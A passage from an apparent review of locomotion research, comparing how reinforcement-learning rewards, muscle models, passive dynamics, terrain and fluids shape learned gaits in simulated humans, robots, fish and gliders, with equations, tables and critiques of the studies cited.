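In addition to the power-saving policy that chose among the 11 gaits, Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained two more, one to keep the body steady and one to smooth the joints' motion. On the flatter parts of a mixed course, the power-saving policy often walked, while the steadying policy chose a trot and the smoothing policy chose an amble, a four-beat gait faster than a walk. At higher speeds, all three used bounding gaits more. Each policy did better than the other two on its own measure.

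This is the clearest demonstration that the goal can determine the gait, because the body, the terrain and the skill at each gait were the same for all three policies. It doesn't show which goal animals have. Bellegarda and Ijspeert describe their rankings as predictions for biologists to test, and note that they depend on the reward used to train the gaits. They also cite simulations of a muscle-driven horse that reproduced several gaits but never changed to a gallop on its own.

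For a more direct test, researchers could load a simulated horse with weights and train one set of policies to save energy, another to limit peak force and a third to avoid falls, leaving each free to change gait. Real horses carrying weights began to gallop at a lower speed but the same peak force. If only the policies that limited force did the same, that would favour the force explanation for this change of gait. If all three sets did, the test would not distinguish between the explanations.

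## Human walking learned from muscle effort and pain

The legged robots in the studies of energy and gait had motors, and their designers usually penalised motor power. People walk with muscles, which make learning harder and raise the question of which cost to penalise. Schumacher and colleagues rewarded simulated people for walking at a set speed and penalised muscle effort and "pain", their term for heavy loads on joints and feet. Some of the resulting gaits come close to human walking. The researchers also removed parts of the reward to test which costs the resemblance depends on.

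### Why muscles make learning harder

A robot's joint usually has one motor that can turn it either way. A muscle can only pull, so every joint needs at least two muscles, and human legs have many more. The largest model that Schumacher and colleagues trained has 90 muscles but only 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving.

Many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same movement. Suppose one muscle straightens the knee and another, equally strong and with equal leverage, bends it. If the first works at 0.3 of its maximum and the second at 0.1, the knee receives the same net torque as it would at 0.5 and 0.3, but the higher pattern takes more effort. Physiologists call it co-contraction when opposing muscles work at the same time.

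The surplus of muscles also makes trial and error less effective. Learning programs usually explore by adding independent random noise to each command, but Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) point out in *Lambda-Hold Control* that these changes largely cancel out across muscles. If nine equal muscles pull a joint the same way, independent changes add up to about three times the effect of changing one muscle, while a coordinated change adds up to nine times. Muscles on opposite sides of the joint cancel each other further.

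Schumacher and colleagues dealt with this using DEP-RL, an exploration method they had developed earlier. During training, a simple rule occasionally takes over from the policy, exciting muscles that have lengthened and relaxing those that have shortened. This moves whole limbs instead of making them tremble. DEP-RL does not produce natural movement on its own. A simulated ostrich with 120 muscles had learned to run with it, but the ostrich bent its joints too far and heavily co-contracted opposing muscles.

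Simulating muscles can still make predictions of walking more accurate. *Muscle Synergies Facilitate Computational Prediction of Subject-Specific Walking Motions* compared ways of controlling a model of one patient with weakness on one side. When muscle activations controlled the model, the predicted leg movements at 0.8 m/s stayed within or just outside the patient's measured range, whereas every leg joint went beyond that range when the model was controlled by torques applied directly to the joints.

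### Reflex models and running contests

Before they used reinforcement learning, researchers usually started with a hypothesis about how the nervous system controls walking, built it into a simulation and compared the result with human data. Often they used a reflex controller, in which each muscle responds to signals such as its own length and force. The designer fixes the reflex pathways, and a search program adjusts their strengths.

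In *Simulating human walking*, Su and Gutierrez-Farewik (2023) made a two-dimensional model with 18 muscles walk by adjusting 37 control parameters and 12 that described its starting posture. The reward favoured staying upright and taking steps, and penalised muscle effort and a tilted pelvis. With no target speed, the model settled at 1.45 m/s, close to the 1.41 m/s that their human participants found comfortable. Its hip and knee curves matched human ones closely (correlations of 0.97 and 0.96), but its ankle curve did not (0.09). They describe the method as reinforcement learning, but the search was evolutionary, like the one that found the optimal C-start.

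Public contests encouraged researchers to replace the reflexes with a neural network. In the Learning to Run challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, entrants trained a muscle-driven skeleton to run. In *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021) present such contests as a way to work towards predicting how people will move in new environments, which they call a grand scientific challenge. But a contest that rewards distance or speed does not require a human-like gait.

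Schumacher and colleagues considered only one earlier learning study comparable to theirs. That study produced human-like joint movement in a two-dimensional model with 18 muscles, using seven reward terms whose weights changed in several planned stages. Schumacher and colleagues suspected that each new model would need its own hand-made plan, and they looked for a single reward that worked for several models.

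### Speed minus effort minus pain

Their reward has three parts:

r = r_vel − c_effort − c_pain

The speed term is exp[−(v − 1.2)²] when the walker's speed v is below 1.2 m/s, and 1 otherwise. A walker that stands still receives 0.24 per step, and one moving at 1 m/s receives 0.96. Going faster than 1.2 m/s takes extra effort without increasing this term, so the reward doesn't favor higher speeds.

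The effort term is

c_effort = α(t)·Σaₘ³ + w₁·(1/M)·Σ(uₘ − uₘ′)² + w₂·N.

Here aₘ is the activity of muscle m, uₘ is the command it receives, uₘ′ is the previous command, and M is the number of muscles. N is the number of muscles working above 15 per cent of their maximum. Because the first part cubes the activity, doubling a muscle's activity makes its penalty eight times as large. In the knee example above, the pattern with more co-contraction would receive more than five times the penalty of the other. The second part penalises jerky commands. The third favours using few muscles at a time, as people do, especially while a leg swings forward. Schumacher and colleagues thought the best solution should have this property even without the third part, but found that they needed it in practice. They also capped every command at half its maximum.

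The pain term is

c_pain = w₃·Στⱼ + w₄·max(0, F/W − 1.2).

When joint j bends past its normal range, the simulator pushes it back with torque τⱼ, as ligaments and other soft tissue would. F is the total ground force on both feet, and W is body weight. Only loads above 1.2 times body weight count.

With only the effort term, a walker could save muscle effort by bending its knee backwards until the joint limit holds the leg straight, which would risk injury in a person. The pain term penalizes this. Both kinds of pain are close to zero in ordinary walking, so the term mainly rules out harmful gaits and has little influence on the choice among the rest.

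An earlier preprint of the study, *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023), lists w₁ to w₄ as 0.097, 1.579, 0.131 and 0.073. With these weights, the formula as written would subtract more for one active muscle than the whole speed term adds, so the software presumably scales the terms differently. The published code is therefore the better starting point for reproducing the result.

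### Raising the effort weight only while walking succeeds

A heavy effort penalty at the start of training can teach the walker to do almost nothing, as a heavy energy penalty can with a robot. Once the walker has learned to walk, the same penalty can produce an economical gait. Schumacher and colleagues therefore started the penalty's weight, α, at zero and adjusted it after every training episode.

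The rule keeps a running average of the walker's speed reward per episode. If this average has been above a threshold for several episodes, α rises by a small step. If the average falls below the threshold, α drops by the same step. If the average has only just recovered, α stays the same and later steps become 10 per cent smaller. With the published settings, a walker starting from scratch has to stay above the threshold for four episodes before α begins to rise. The decreasing step size prevents an endless cycle in which the penalty grows, the walker falls and the penalty shrinks again.

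The algorithm printed in the journal article has a plus sign in the step where α should decrease. The article's text describes a decrease, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) later restates the algorithm with a minus sign.

The learning program also reuses old experience collected when α was different. It recalculates the effort penalty for each stored step with the current α, so that it does not learn from outdated penalties.

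Each model thus gets its own schedule. In the simpler models, α climbed quickly. In the complex ones, walking collapsed many times before the steps became small enough, and α levelled off at a lower value. Milosevic and colleagues interpret the rule as an informal way of solving a constrained problem, in which the walker looks for the gait that takes the least effort while keeping up the speed and avoiding pain. The method used on the humanoid BRUCE did the reverse, treating energy as the constraint.

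### Four models and one reward

Schumacher and colleagues trained four models with the same reward and weights, using ten random seeds and 100 million simulation steps per run. Three models ran in Hyfydy, a simulator built for biomechanical accuracy. The fourth, MyoLeg, ran in MuJoCo, a faster simulator with simpler muscles. The table gives results for each model's most human-like policy and for a reflex controller. The match is the share of the gait cycle in which the average curve lies within the human range.

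| Model and controller | Degrees of freedom | Muscles | Match with people | Distance on uneven ground (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0918 (two-dimensional), reflexes | 9 | 18 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| H0918 (two-dimensional), learned | 9 | 18 | 0.67 | 10.4 |
| H1622, learned | 16 | 22 | 0.73 | 5.6 |
| H2190, learned | 21 | 90 | 0.50 | 10.6 |
| MyoLeg, learned | 20 | 80 | 0.43 | not tested |

On flat ground, the learned policy for the two-dimensional model was no more human-like than the reflex controller, whose gait Schumacher and colleagues judged more natural. The learned policy was more robust on uneven ground. It typically crossed a whole course of ten one-metre tiles with random slopes of up to 5 degrees, while the reflex controllers fell after about a quarter of it. No controller had been trained on this course. The reflex controller did not produce stable walking in the other models.

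The 90-muscle model, H2190, crossed the course, while the 22-muscle one completed about half of it, so more muscles did not mean less robustness. But the two largest models walked less like people than the smaller ones did. H2190 bent its knees too little, and MyoLeg swayed from side to side. In both, the leg swung forward less passively than it does in people.

The researchers also trained the models to run as fast as possible. They replaced the speed term with the speed itself, removed the effort penalties, kept the pain terms, and added a penalty for the legs hitting each other. The models reached 5.0 to 6.5 m/s. Even with the pain terms, their running matched human running less closely than their walking had matched human walking, and their knees again bent too little.

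### What happened without effort or pain

Schumacher and colleagues tested three reduced rewards, each with ten seeds. The first removed the cubed muscle activity by setting α to zero but kept the other effort terms. The second removed all effort terms and the cap on commands. The third kept only the speed term. The full reward gave the best match with people and the lowest muscle activity, and the speed-only reward gave the worst match.

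They conclude that leaving out pain damages the gait most. This is a reasonable reading, because the walkers with pain terms but no effort penalty looked more human than the speed-only walkers. But the paper doesn't report a walker with an effort penalty and no pain terms, which should have the most incentive to lock its knees. The experiment shows that pain terms help when there is no effort penalty, but not how much they add when there is one.

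Setting α to zero also removes the main effort penalty completely, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adapting α. A constant α is a fairer comparison. Schumacher and colleagues tried this too and report that the gait was less human-like, but they give no figures.

Schumacher and colleagues also replaced muscle effort with an estimate of metabolic energy or cost of transport. The walkers sometimes used little muscle activity, but their joints moved less like human ones. The researchers suspect that saving energy is too weak an incentive when the learner is free to use any pattern of muscle activity. Several more specific instructions also failed to produce natural movement. Setting a rhythm for the hips, holding certain joints at chosen angles and limiting the rotation of the torso all made walking stable, but kept the walker from reducing its effort.

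### Where human data entered

The reward used no human recordings, unlike rewards in imitation work. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026), for example, rewards a muscle-driven model for tracking recorded joint angles and torques and penalizes metabolic power.

Schumacher and colleagues did, however, use human data to choose w₁ to w₄ and to pick the policy they reported, which was the best match among all the saved stages of ten runs. Their ranges around the scores in the table come from five trials of that one policy, so they do not measure the variation between seeds, which was large for MyoLeg.

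It is also unclear what the scores mean, because the article defines the human range in two ways. Its results section uses one standard deviation either side of the average, which puts the two simpler models close to the 0.68 expected of a real person. Its methods section uses everything between the lowest and highest values of any participant. Under that definition every participant would score 1, and 0.67 would be much less impressive.

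### Limits in place of penalties

Milosevic and colleagues kept the same goals but removed the changing weight. Their reward depends only on effort, from 1 when the muscles are inactive to 0 when they are all at the maximum allowed. They treat speed and pain as constraints instead. These include keeping speed between 1.085 and 1.315 m/s, ground force on either foot at or below 1.3 times body weight, and torque at the knee's joint limit at or below 80 newton metres.

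When the walker exceeds a limit, the method multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by

exp(−λ·Σcᵢ),

where cᵢ is the size of each violation and λ is 0.2. A knee torque at twice its limit gives c = 1 and a factor of 0.82. The walker loses 18 per cent of that step's reward and of all the reward that follows. If the violation lasts ten steps, only about 14 per cent of the later reward remains. The effect resembles ending the episode after a fall, except that the loss is gradual and the simulation continues.

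Milosevic and colleagues compared this method with the adaptive effort weight on three of the same models, with three seeds each. On the 90-muscle model, the best match with people was 62.9 per cent for the limits and 64.6 per cent for the adaptive weight. Their measure deducts points for how far a curve leaves the human range, so these scores are not comparable with the 0.50 in the table above. They averaged the score over the seeds before choosing the best moment, which is fairer than picking the best single run. Training was steadier with the limits.

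The limits also bring in human data, since Milosevic and colleagues searched extensively for the values that gave the most human-like gait. The result was most sensitive to the knee limit, which supports the idea that joint loads matter. In a simpler test with only a minimum speed, the walkers used more effort than they did with all the limits in place. The extra limits apparently steered learning towards an economical gait that it would not otherwise have reached.

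Another finding suggests that this reward does not exactly describe what people optimise. With the limits, the two-dimensional model was most human-like after 4 million of its 100 million training steps, and the 90-muscle model after 21 million. Both then became less human-like as training continued with the same reward. If people optimised exactly this reward, and the simulated body were accurate, better optimisation should have brought the gait closer to theirs.

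### Reflexes beneath a learned policy

Two studies from 2026 make walking or running more lifelike by changing what the policy controls. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, gave a two-dimensional model with 18 muscles a fixed set of reflexes. Their policy adjusts only four reflex settings, each by up to half its normal value. These settings affect leg swing, knee support and ankle push-off. The reward includes penalties for muscle use, joint limits and ground forces that are very similar to those Schumacher and colleagues introduced.

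At 1.2 m/s, the joint movements scored 92.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 75.6 and 40.8 for two policies that controlled all 18 muscles directly. The difference was larger for ground forces, which scored 89.1, compared with 21.5 and 0. One of the directly controlled walkers therefore had fairly human joint angles but did not push on the ground as people do.

Much of this resemblance probably comes from the reflexes, which already produce a walk when the policy does nothing. The comparison of normal walking doesn't include the reflex controller on its own, so it doesn't show how much the policy improved the gait. The competing methods may also have been weak. The method that scored 40.8 used DEP-RL, but Milosevic and colleagues scored about 76 on a similar scale when they combined DEP-RL with the adaptive effort weight on the same type of model.

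Lee and colleagues used a simpler reflex and removed effort and pain from the reward. Their policy gives each of 90 muscles a threshold length λ, unrelated to the λ in the previous method. The muscle's excitation is

e = 50·(ℓ − λ) + 0.1·max(0, v),

kept between 0 and 1, where ℓ is the muscle's length and v is the speed at which it is lengthening, both relative to its optimal length. A muscle 1 per cent longer than its threshold is therefore half excited. The policy changes the thresholds only about eight times per stride, and the reflex does the rest. Muscles that lengthen together also contract together, so random changes to the thresholds move whole limbs.

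The model's only goal was to run forwards as fast as possible without drifting sideways. It learned to run at up to 4.7 m/s with alternating, nearly symmetrical strides and a single peak of ground force per step. Its joint curves had roughly human shapes, but at 4.5 m/s its knees bent much less than the 117 degrees measured in people. Its muscle activity matched human recordings only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.42. The calf muscles matched well (0.80 to 0.87), but the main muscle at the front of the shin was active at the wrong times (−0.44).

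This shows that effort and pain terms are not always necessary for a human-like gait. It is consistent with the walking results, because running at top speed leaves fewer choices than walking at 1.2 m/s, and the reflex already coordinates the muscles. Without the reflex, policies trained on the same speed reward did badly. With two of the four methods tested, the model took a step or two and dived to the ground, and with a third, DEP-RL, it moved at 2.6 m/s with a lopsided gait. Schumacher and colleagues had reached 6.5 m/s with DEP-RL and the same model when they included pain terms. Their version of the model may have had stronger muscles, but the gap suggests that penalising pain can help a model learn to run fast and look more human.

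### Predicting changes outside the tuning

A reward tuned on ordinary walking should also predict how people walk in other conditions. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly with trajectory optimisation, an older method and the main tool of predictive gait simulation. *Predictive Simulation Generates Human Adaptations during Loaded and Inclined Walking* describes the aim of such simulation as generating a gait from high-level goals, such as a target speed and low metabolic energy use, without recorded motion.

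Trajectory optimisation solves for the muscle commands and body positions throughout one stride all together, subject to the laws of motion, instead of learning by trial and error. It produces one ideal stride rather than a policy, so it does not specify how the walker should respond to a stumble.

*Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations* (Afschrift, Kistemaker and colleagues, 2025) tested a three-dimensional model with 92 muscles. The simulations minimized a weighted sum of squared metabolic power, muscle activity, joint acceleration and passive joint torque, plus small terms for the arms and for smoothness. Passive torque plays a similar role to joint-limit pain. The weighted sum came from *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models*, in which researchers adjusted the weights by hand until the model walked realistically at 1.3 m/s.

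Afschrift and colleagues left every weight unchanged and simulated the conditions of nine published experiments. The table shows how well the model predicted changes from ordinary walking. R² is the share of the measured variation that the predictions account for.

| What changed | Stride frequency: R² | Size of predicted change | Metabolic power: R² | Size of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
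| Walking speed | 0.99 | 10% too large | 0.92 | 10% too small |
| Weights on the body | 0.99 | 30% too small | 0.81 | 21% too small |
| Slope | 0.03 | 90% too small | 0.93 | 27% too small |

This is strong evidence that an objective function fitted to one speed can capture something general about walking. The model also reproduced most changes in joint angles between 0.7 and 1.6 m/s. From 1.8 m/s it switched to running without being instructed to, while people usually switch at about 2 m/s. But on slopes it failed to reproduce how people change their stride frequency, and it underestimated the energy they use.

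Part of the energy error comes from the muscles. The model's muscles could convert up to 58 per cent of their energy into mechanical work on average, whereas laboratory measurements give 20 to 30 per cent. They also did too much work, and on level ground the two errors roughly cancelled out. When Afschrift and colleagues used a more realistic efficiency in the cost function, the energy predictions for different speeds improved, but the walking became much less human.

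These errors may also be part of the reason Schumacher and colleagues got poor gaits from a metabolic-energy reward. A learner that minimises a flawed estimate of energy use will find gaits that save energy only according to that estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence that people do not save energy when they walk.

An experiment on human preferences gives better evidence that people minimise more than energy when they walk. People chose between walking up a slope and walking in a crouch on level ground. Crouching takes about as much energy as climbing a 12 per cent slope but strains some muscles more. People preferred the crouch only once the slope exceeded roughly 12 to 18 per cent, which suggests that they will use some extra energy to avoid overloading muscles. The simulated cost function was lower for crouching at every slope tested, including 6 per cent, so it predicted the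 wrong choice on gentle slopes. Testing a cost function against such choices can reveal errors that a good match at one speed would hide.

Schumacher and colleagues measured how far the models walked on uneven ground, but not whether they adapted as people do. A direct test of the reward would keep its weights fixed, add mass to the simulated ankles, retrain the policy and compare the resulting strides with those of people wearing ankle weights.

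Several of these methods reproduce ankle motion poorly. The reflex model had a poor ankle curve, the simpler learned walkers did not roll properly over the foot, and the optimised stride moved the ankle too little in both directions while the foot was on the ground. *Modeling toes contributes to realistic stance knee mechanics in three-dimensional predictive simulations* lists ankle motion among the features that predictive simulations have struggled to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues are an exception, with an ankle score of 88.6 at 1.2 m/s. Because the other studies used different cost functions and search methods, the shared error may come from the simulated body. Milosevic and colleagues suspect the feet, which in their models have no toes or soft tissue.

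## What the body, the ground and the fluid contribute

Inaccurately modelled feet may explain why several muscle-driven models make the same errors at the ankle. The body can also explain much of what learned movements get right. Gravity, leg shape, the ground and the surrounding water or air favour certain ways of moving, so learners with very different rewards may end up moving alike. The clearest example of this physical influence is a machine that walks without a reward or controller.

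### Walking downhill without a motor

In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), the engineer Tad McGeer described a machine that walked down a gentle slope with no motor driving its stride. Its straight legs hung from a common hip and ended in curved feet. The legs moved in two pairs, one inner and one outer, which kept the machine from tipping sideways.

The physics is easiest to follow in a rimless wheel, which has spokes but no rim and rolls from one spoke to the next. Sripada and Warrier (2025), in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, give the equations for spokes of length l set at an angle of 2α to each other. The spoke on the ground behaves like an upside-down pendulum:

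θ̈ = (g/l)·sin θ,

where θ is its angle from the vertical. When the next spoke lands, the impact slows the wheel:

θ̇⁺ = θ̇⁻·cos 2α.

With spokes 30 degrees apart, the wheel keeps 87 per cent of its speed at each landing and therefore 75 per cent of its kinetic energy. Each step downhill also adds a fixed amount of energy, E, because the wheel drops by the same height every time. If K is the kinetic energy just after one landing, then after the next it is

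K′ = 0.75·(K + E).

The wheel settles at K = 3E. If a bump leaves it with too much energy, it loses a quarter of the excess at every step, and a shortfall also shrinks by a quarter per step. The wheel therefore returns to its steady speed unless it becomes too slow to tip over the next spoke, in which case it stops. With spokes 1 m long on a 3-degree slope, it settles at about 1.3 m/s just after each landing, close to a normal human walking speed.

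A passive walker has two legs in place of the spokes. While one leg carries the body over the planted foot, the other swings forward from the hip like a pendulum. If the swinging leg has the right length and weight, it arrives in time for the next step. The curved feet roll along the ground and soften each impact.

On level ground, something has to replace the energy that the slope supplied. Sripada and Warrier's 25 cm robot does this by briefly lengthening the leg it stands on. It walked at 0.18 m/s with a 35 mm stride. People also use muscles to swing their legs and to recover from stumbles that would topple a passive machine, but gravity can still largely produce the arc of the body and the swing of the free leg.

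### Familiar gaits from minimal models

*Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running* (Srinivasan and Ruina, 2006) addresses why people run, which passive walkers do not explain. The model's body was a point mass on two weightless legs that could change length. A computer searched for the movement that took the least work at each speed and step length, with no gait prescribed. At low speeds the body vaulted over a straight leg, as in walking, and at high speeds it bounced from leg to leg, as in running. In between, the search found a less familiar gait that combined the vault with a short flight.

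A simplified calculation shows why the best gait changes. Consider a body of mass m that takes short steps of length d at speed v, on legs of length l. A walker has to redirect the body from falling to rising each time it changes legs. With a well-timed push-off, this takes work of mv²d²/(8l²) per step. A runner without springs has to throw the body upwards far enough to stay in the air between footfalls, which takes mg²d²/(8v²). Dividing the first by the second gives

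work of walking / work of running = (v²/(g·l))²,

which is the square of the Froude number. At 1.2 m/s, an adult would do about a fortieth as much work by walking as by running. The two are equal at a Froude number of 1, or about 3 m/s. People switch earlier, at about 2 m/s, perhaps partly because their tendons return some of the energy of each landing.

Polet and Bertram (2019) extended the approach to four legs in *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking*. Their model had two masses joined by a rigid trunk, and its gaits minimized a combination of work and a penalty on abrupt changes of force. With proportions and stride lengths taken from dogs, it walked with four separate footfalls at low speeds and trotted at intermediate ones, changing gait at a realistic speed for a dog. The ground forces had two peaks in the walk and one in the trot, as they do in real dogs, although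 the model had no springs.

Both models minimise a form of effort, so they cannot rule out other goals. But they show that a model without muscles, nerves or a spinal rhythm can still produce a walk, a run or a trot.

### A learned walker with passive hips

In *Multimodal bipedal locomotion generation with passive dynamics via deep reinforcement learning*, Koseki, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to control a body based on a passive walker. The simulated biped weighs 40 kg and cannot move sideways. Its hips have springs but no motors, so the policy cannot swing the legs directly. The policy controls only two actuators, which push each thigh up and down along the leg.

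The policy receives a single speed command, ω, which is also the weight on speed in the reward. In the last stage of training, the reward was

r = (−0.2·|Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁| + ω·v + other terms)/(1 + ω),

where v is forward speed and E is the body's total energy, including energy stored in its springs. The other terms rewarded staying up, swinging the legs and moving symmetrically, and penalised moving backwards.

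With ω at zero the biped walked at about 0.5 m/s, and at the highest commands it ran at 3 m/s. In the walk, its kinetic energy fell as its body rose and increased as it sank, as when a person vaults over a straight leg. In the run, kinetic and potential energy fell together after landing while the springs stored energy, and both rose again before take-off. People show the same two patterns when they walk and run.

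The reward encouraged this match, because exchanging energy between forms is a good way to keep the total constant. Before Koseki and colleagues added the energy penalty, training produced neither gait. But the penalty did not specify how the body should exchange its energy. Training with the same penalty produced a pendulum-like exchange at low speed and spring storage at high speed, both of which the body made possible.

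The biped's speeds matched human speeds less well. Steady running began at 1.81 m/s, a Froude number of 0.42, which is close to where people start to run. But steady walking ended at only 0.63 m/s, a Froude number of 0.05. Between those speeds, the biped mixed walking and running steps irregularly, whereas people just walk faster. The unpowered hips may be the reason, since people change how they use their hip muscles as they speed up. The biped could also handle only small steps in the ground, up to 1 cm when walking and 0.8 cm when running.

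### Obstacles instead of detailed rewards

Varied ground can do some of the work of a detailed reward. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, made an early and ambitious test of this idea at DeepMind. They trained three simulated bodies on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and overhead platforms, and generated a new course for every episode. The four-legged body received

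r = v + 0.05·n − 0.01·‖u‖²,

where v is forward speed, n runs from 1 when the body is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and u is the set of motor commands. The rewards for the other two bodies were also mostly for forward speed.

A two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane learned to run, jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to jump gaps and steer around walls. The reward had no term for jumping, crouching or turning, and these skills appeared reliably across random seeds. Policies trained on hurdles tended to perform better than policies trained on flat ground when friction, slope or motor strength changed.

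The humanoid's gaits were much less consistent, differing greatly between seeds, and Heess and colleagues described many results of such training as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". They obtained several good-looking gaits for each terrain, but judged these by eye and did not compare any of the three bodies with animal data.

The difference between the bodies makes sense if obstacles determine what a body must do but not how it does it. The walker could not step sideways, so it had to go over a hurdle. It had only six motors, and its reward also specified an upright trunk and a target height. The humanoid had 21 motors, and clearing a hurdle requires little of its arms. Similarly, uneven ground stabilised the gait of Fu and colleagues' robot but did not by itself make the robot save energy.

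### Swimming in another fish's wake

A swimming fish leaves a trail of vortices, and biologists have long suspected that fish in schools save energy by using their neighbours' vortices. In 1973 Daniel Weihs proposed that each fish should swim midway between the two ahead of it, which would arrange the school in a diamond pattern. A fish directly behind another would have to swim against the water that the leader pushes backwards. *Synchronised Swimming of Two Fish* (2016) notes that the evidence on real schools is mixed, and that diamonds were rare in one influential set of observations.

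*Efficient collective swimming by harnessing vortices through deep reinforcement learning* (Verma, Novati and Koumoutsakos, 2018) let a simulated follower find its own position behind a leader. Its only goal was to swim as efficiently as possible, according to Ulmer (2018), who reported for the Swiss supercomputing centre that ran the simulations. The follower learned to swim into the leader's vortices, although it could have swum in calm water. It stayed to one side of the leader's path and split each vortex with its head. The fragments then travelled along its body and provided thrust, without disadvantaging the leader.

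Live fish use vortices in a similar way, but in a slightly different place. Thandiackal and Lauder (2023), in *In-line swimming dynamics revealed by fish interacting with a robotic mechanism*, put brook trout in a flow tank with a flapping foil that produced a fish-like wake. The trout could swim anywhere, and they settled behind the foil. Smaller trout beat their tails 28 per cent less often than when the foil was still, and larger ones 15 per cent less often. Both came close to the foil's two beats per second. Like the simulated follower, the trout split the vortices, and part of each one rolled along the body.

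The trout results therefore support the mechanism that the simulated follower learned, but not its position. The simulated follower swam most efficiently to one side of the leader's path, whereas the trout swam in line with the foil and still beat their tails less often. The foil may explain some of the difference, because it was taller than a fish's tail and produced a flatter, more uniform wake. Thandiackal and Lauder inferred the energy saving from slower tail beats and lower pressure on the head, rather than measuring the energy the fish used.

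Other experiments did measure energy use. Zhang and Lauder (2024), in *Energy conservation by collective movement in schooling fish*, found that giant danio, a small freshwater species, used up to 56 per cent less energy per tail beat in a school than alone. *Collective movement of schooling fish reduces the costs of locomotion* reports a saving of 32 per cent in turbulent water at six body lengths per second. These figures confirm that swimming together saves energy, but not that the fish save it in the way the simulated follower did. There is also no clear best formation. Heydari (2024) points out that fish in one experiment moved side by side as the current became faster, although fish in another school were measured saving less energy side by side than on a diagonal.

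A fish can benefit from vortices without following another fish. The simulated fish in *A numerical study of fish adaption behaviors in complex environments* learned to hold its position in a vortex street, the double row of vortices that forms behind an object in a current, and used the vortices to keep its balance and save energy. Real trout also use their muscles less in such a wake.

### Soaring on thermals and wind

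Many large birds climb without flapping by circling in thermals, which are columns of warm, rising air. In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues (2018) trained a real glider with a 2 m wingspan to do this. The policy's inputs were the glider's bank angle, whether the upward wind was strengthening along the flight path, and whether it was stronger under the left or the right wing. At each decision, the glider changed its bank angle by 15 degrees in either direction or kept it the same.

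The glider's reward was the vertical acceleration of the air at the next step. Rewarding the air's vertical speed did not work, probably because it stays similar for minutes and depends on much more than the glider's latest action. After 15 days of collecting flight data, Reddy and colleagues compared the learned policy with random turning in three-minute trials. The learned policy's median climb rate was 0.35 m/s higher.

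The policy resembled a rule that glider pilots use, which is to turn less tightly when the climb improves and more tightly when it weakens. Reddy and colleagues argued that birds could sense the same cues but did not test this.

Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, compared a learned policy with 243 recorded climbs by wild vultures, totalling 9.4 hours. The simulated glider had a vulture's mass and wing area. It circled at an average radius of about 30 m, similar to the vultures', and its speed, climb rate and bank angle were also similar to theirs.

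Some of this agreement came from the set-up. Flato and colleagues had chosen the strength and size of the simulated thermals to fit the vultures' average climb rate and circling radius. They also had to add to the reward, because a glider rewarded only for climbing became unstable and crashed. A penalty for instability kept it flying, but it did not stay near the thermal until they also penalised its distance from the centre. Flight direction relative to the wind is a more independent comparison. Both the vultures and the glider spent the most time flying downwind, which helps them follow a drifting thermal, although the vultures' pattern was more complicated.

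Albatrosses use a different technique, called dynamic soaring, which relies on the wind being slower near the waves than higher up. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow*, model how the bird's airspeed u changes:

u̇ = −D/m − g·sin θ − ẇ·cos θ·cos ψ.

The first two terms are the effects of drag and gravity. In the third, ẇ is the rate at which the wind around the bird strengthens, θ is the angle of climb, and ψ is the bird's heading relative to the direction the wind is blowing. When the bird climbs against the wind, ẇ is positive and cos ψ is negative, so the term adds airspeed. When the bird descends with the wind, both signs reverse, so the term still adds airspeed. A bird that turns into the wind at the bottom and away from it at the top therefore gains energy on both the climb and the descent.

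The trained glider learned this cycle, although its policy reacted only to its current situation and did not plan a path. Its ground speed in different directions closely matched records of real birds in winds of 6 and 10 m/s. The match was poorer at 18 m/s, for which there were few bird data.

Chen and colleagues then changed the reward. The glider reached the target in 97 per cent of test flights when the reward included both energy gain and progress towards the target, in 95 per cent with progress alone, and in 62 per cent with energy gain alone. The glider had no engine and the target was too far away to reach by gliding, so it had to take energy from the wind whether or not the reward included energy. The soaring cycle is weak evidence of whether an albatross's "reward" includes energy, because any goal that requires a long flight without flapping would favour it.

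### When the body changes

The opposite experiment keeps the reward and changes the body. *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020) attached unpowered wheels to the feet of two simulated bipeds. With the same learning set-up as before, the bipeds learned to skate instead of walk.

A smaller change to the body, such as the spacing of its limbs, can also change the gait that is learned. Many small swimmers move their limbs one after another, in a wave that passes along the body. Bailey and Guy (2025), in *Optimizing metachronal paddling with reinforcement learning at low Reynolds number*, trained a simulated swimmer with rows of stiff paddles in a fluid so viscous that it could not glide. When the paddles were close together, the swimmer learned a wave from back to front, much like the one common in animals. When they were further apart, it learned other patterns. If Bailey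 and Guy had tested only closely spaced paddles, the reward alone could have seemed to explain the match with animals.

A match between a learner's movement and an animal's is therefore partly evidence about mechanics. If a dog-shaped robot on firm ground has only a few good ways of moving at a given speed, its trot may look like a dog's under many rewards. The match supports a particular reward only if other plausible rewards, tested in the same body and surroundings, produce different movement.

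Sripada and Warrier modelled their robot on TARS, a block-shaped robot in the film *Interstellar*, so its body is unlike any animal's. It has four legs side by side, each able to rotate at the hip and change length. Under conventional control, the physical robot can walk and roll like a wheel, as TARS does in the film. It rolls at about 0.51 m/s, nearly three times its walking speed.

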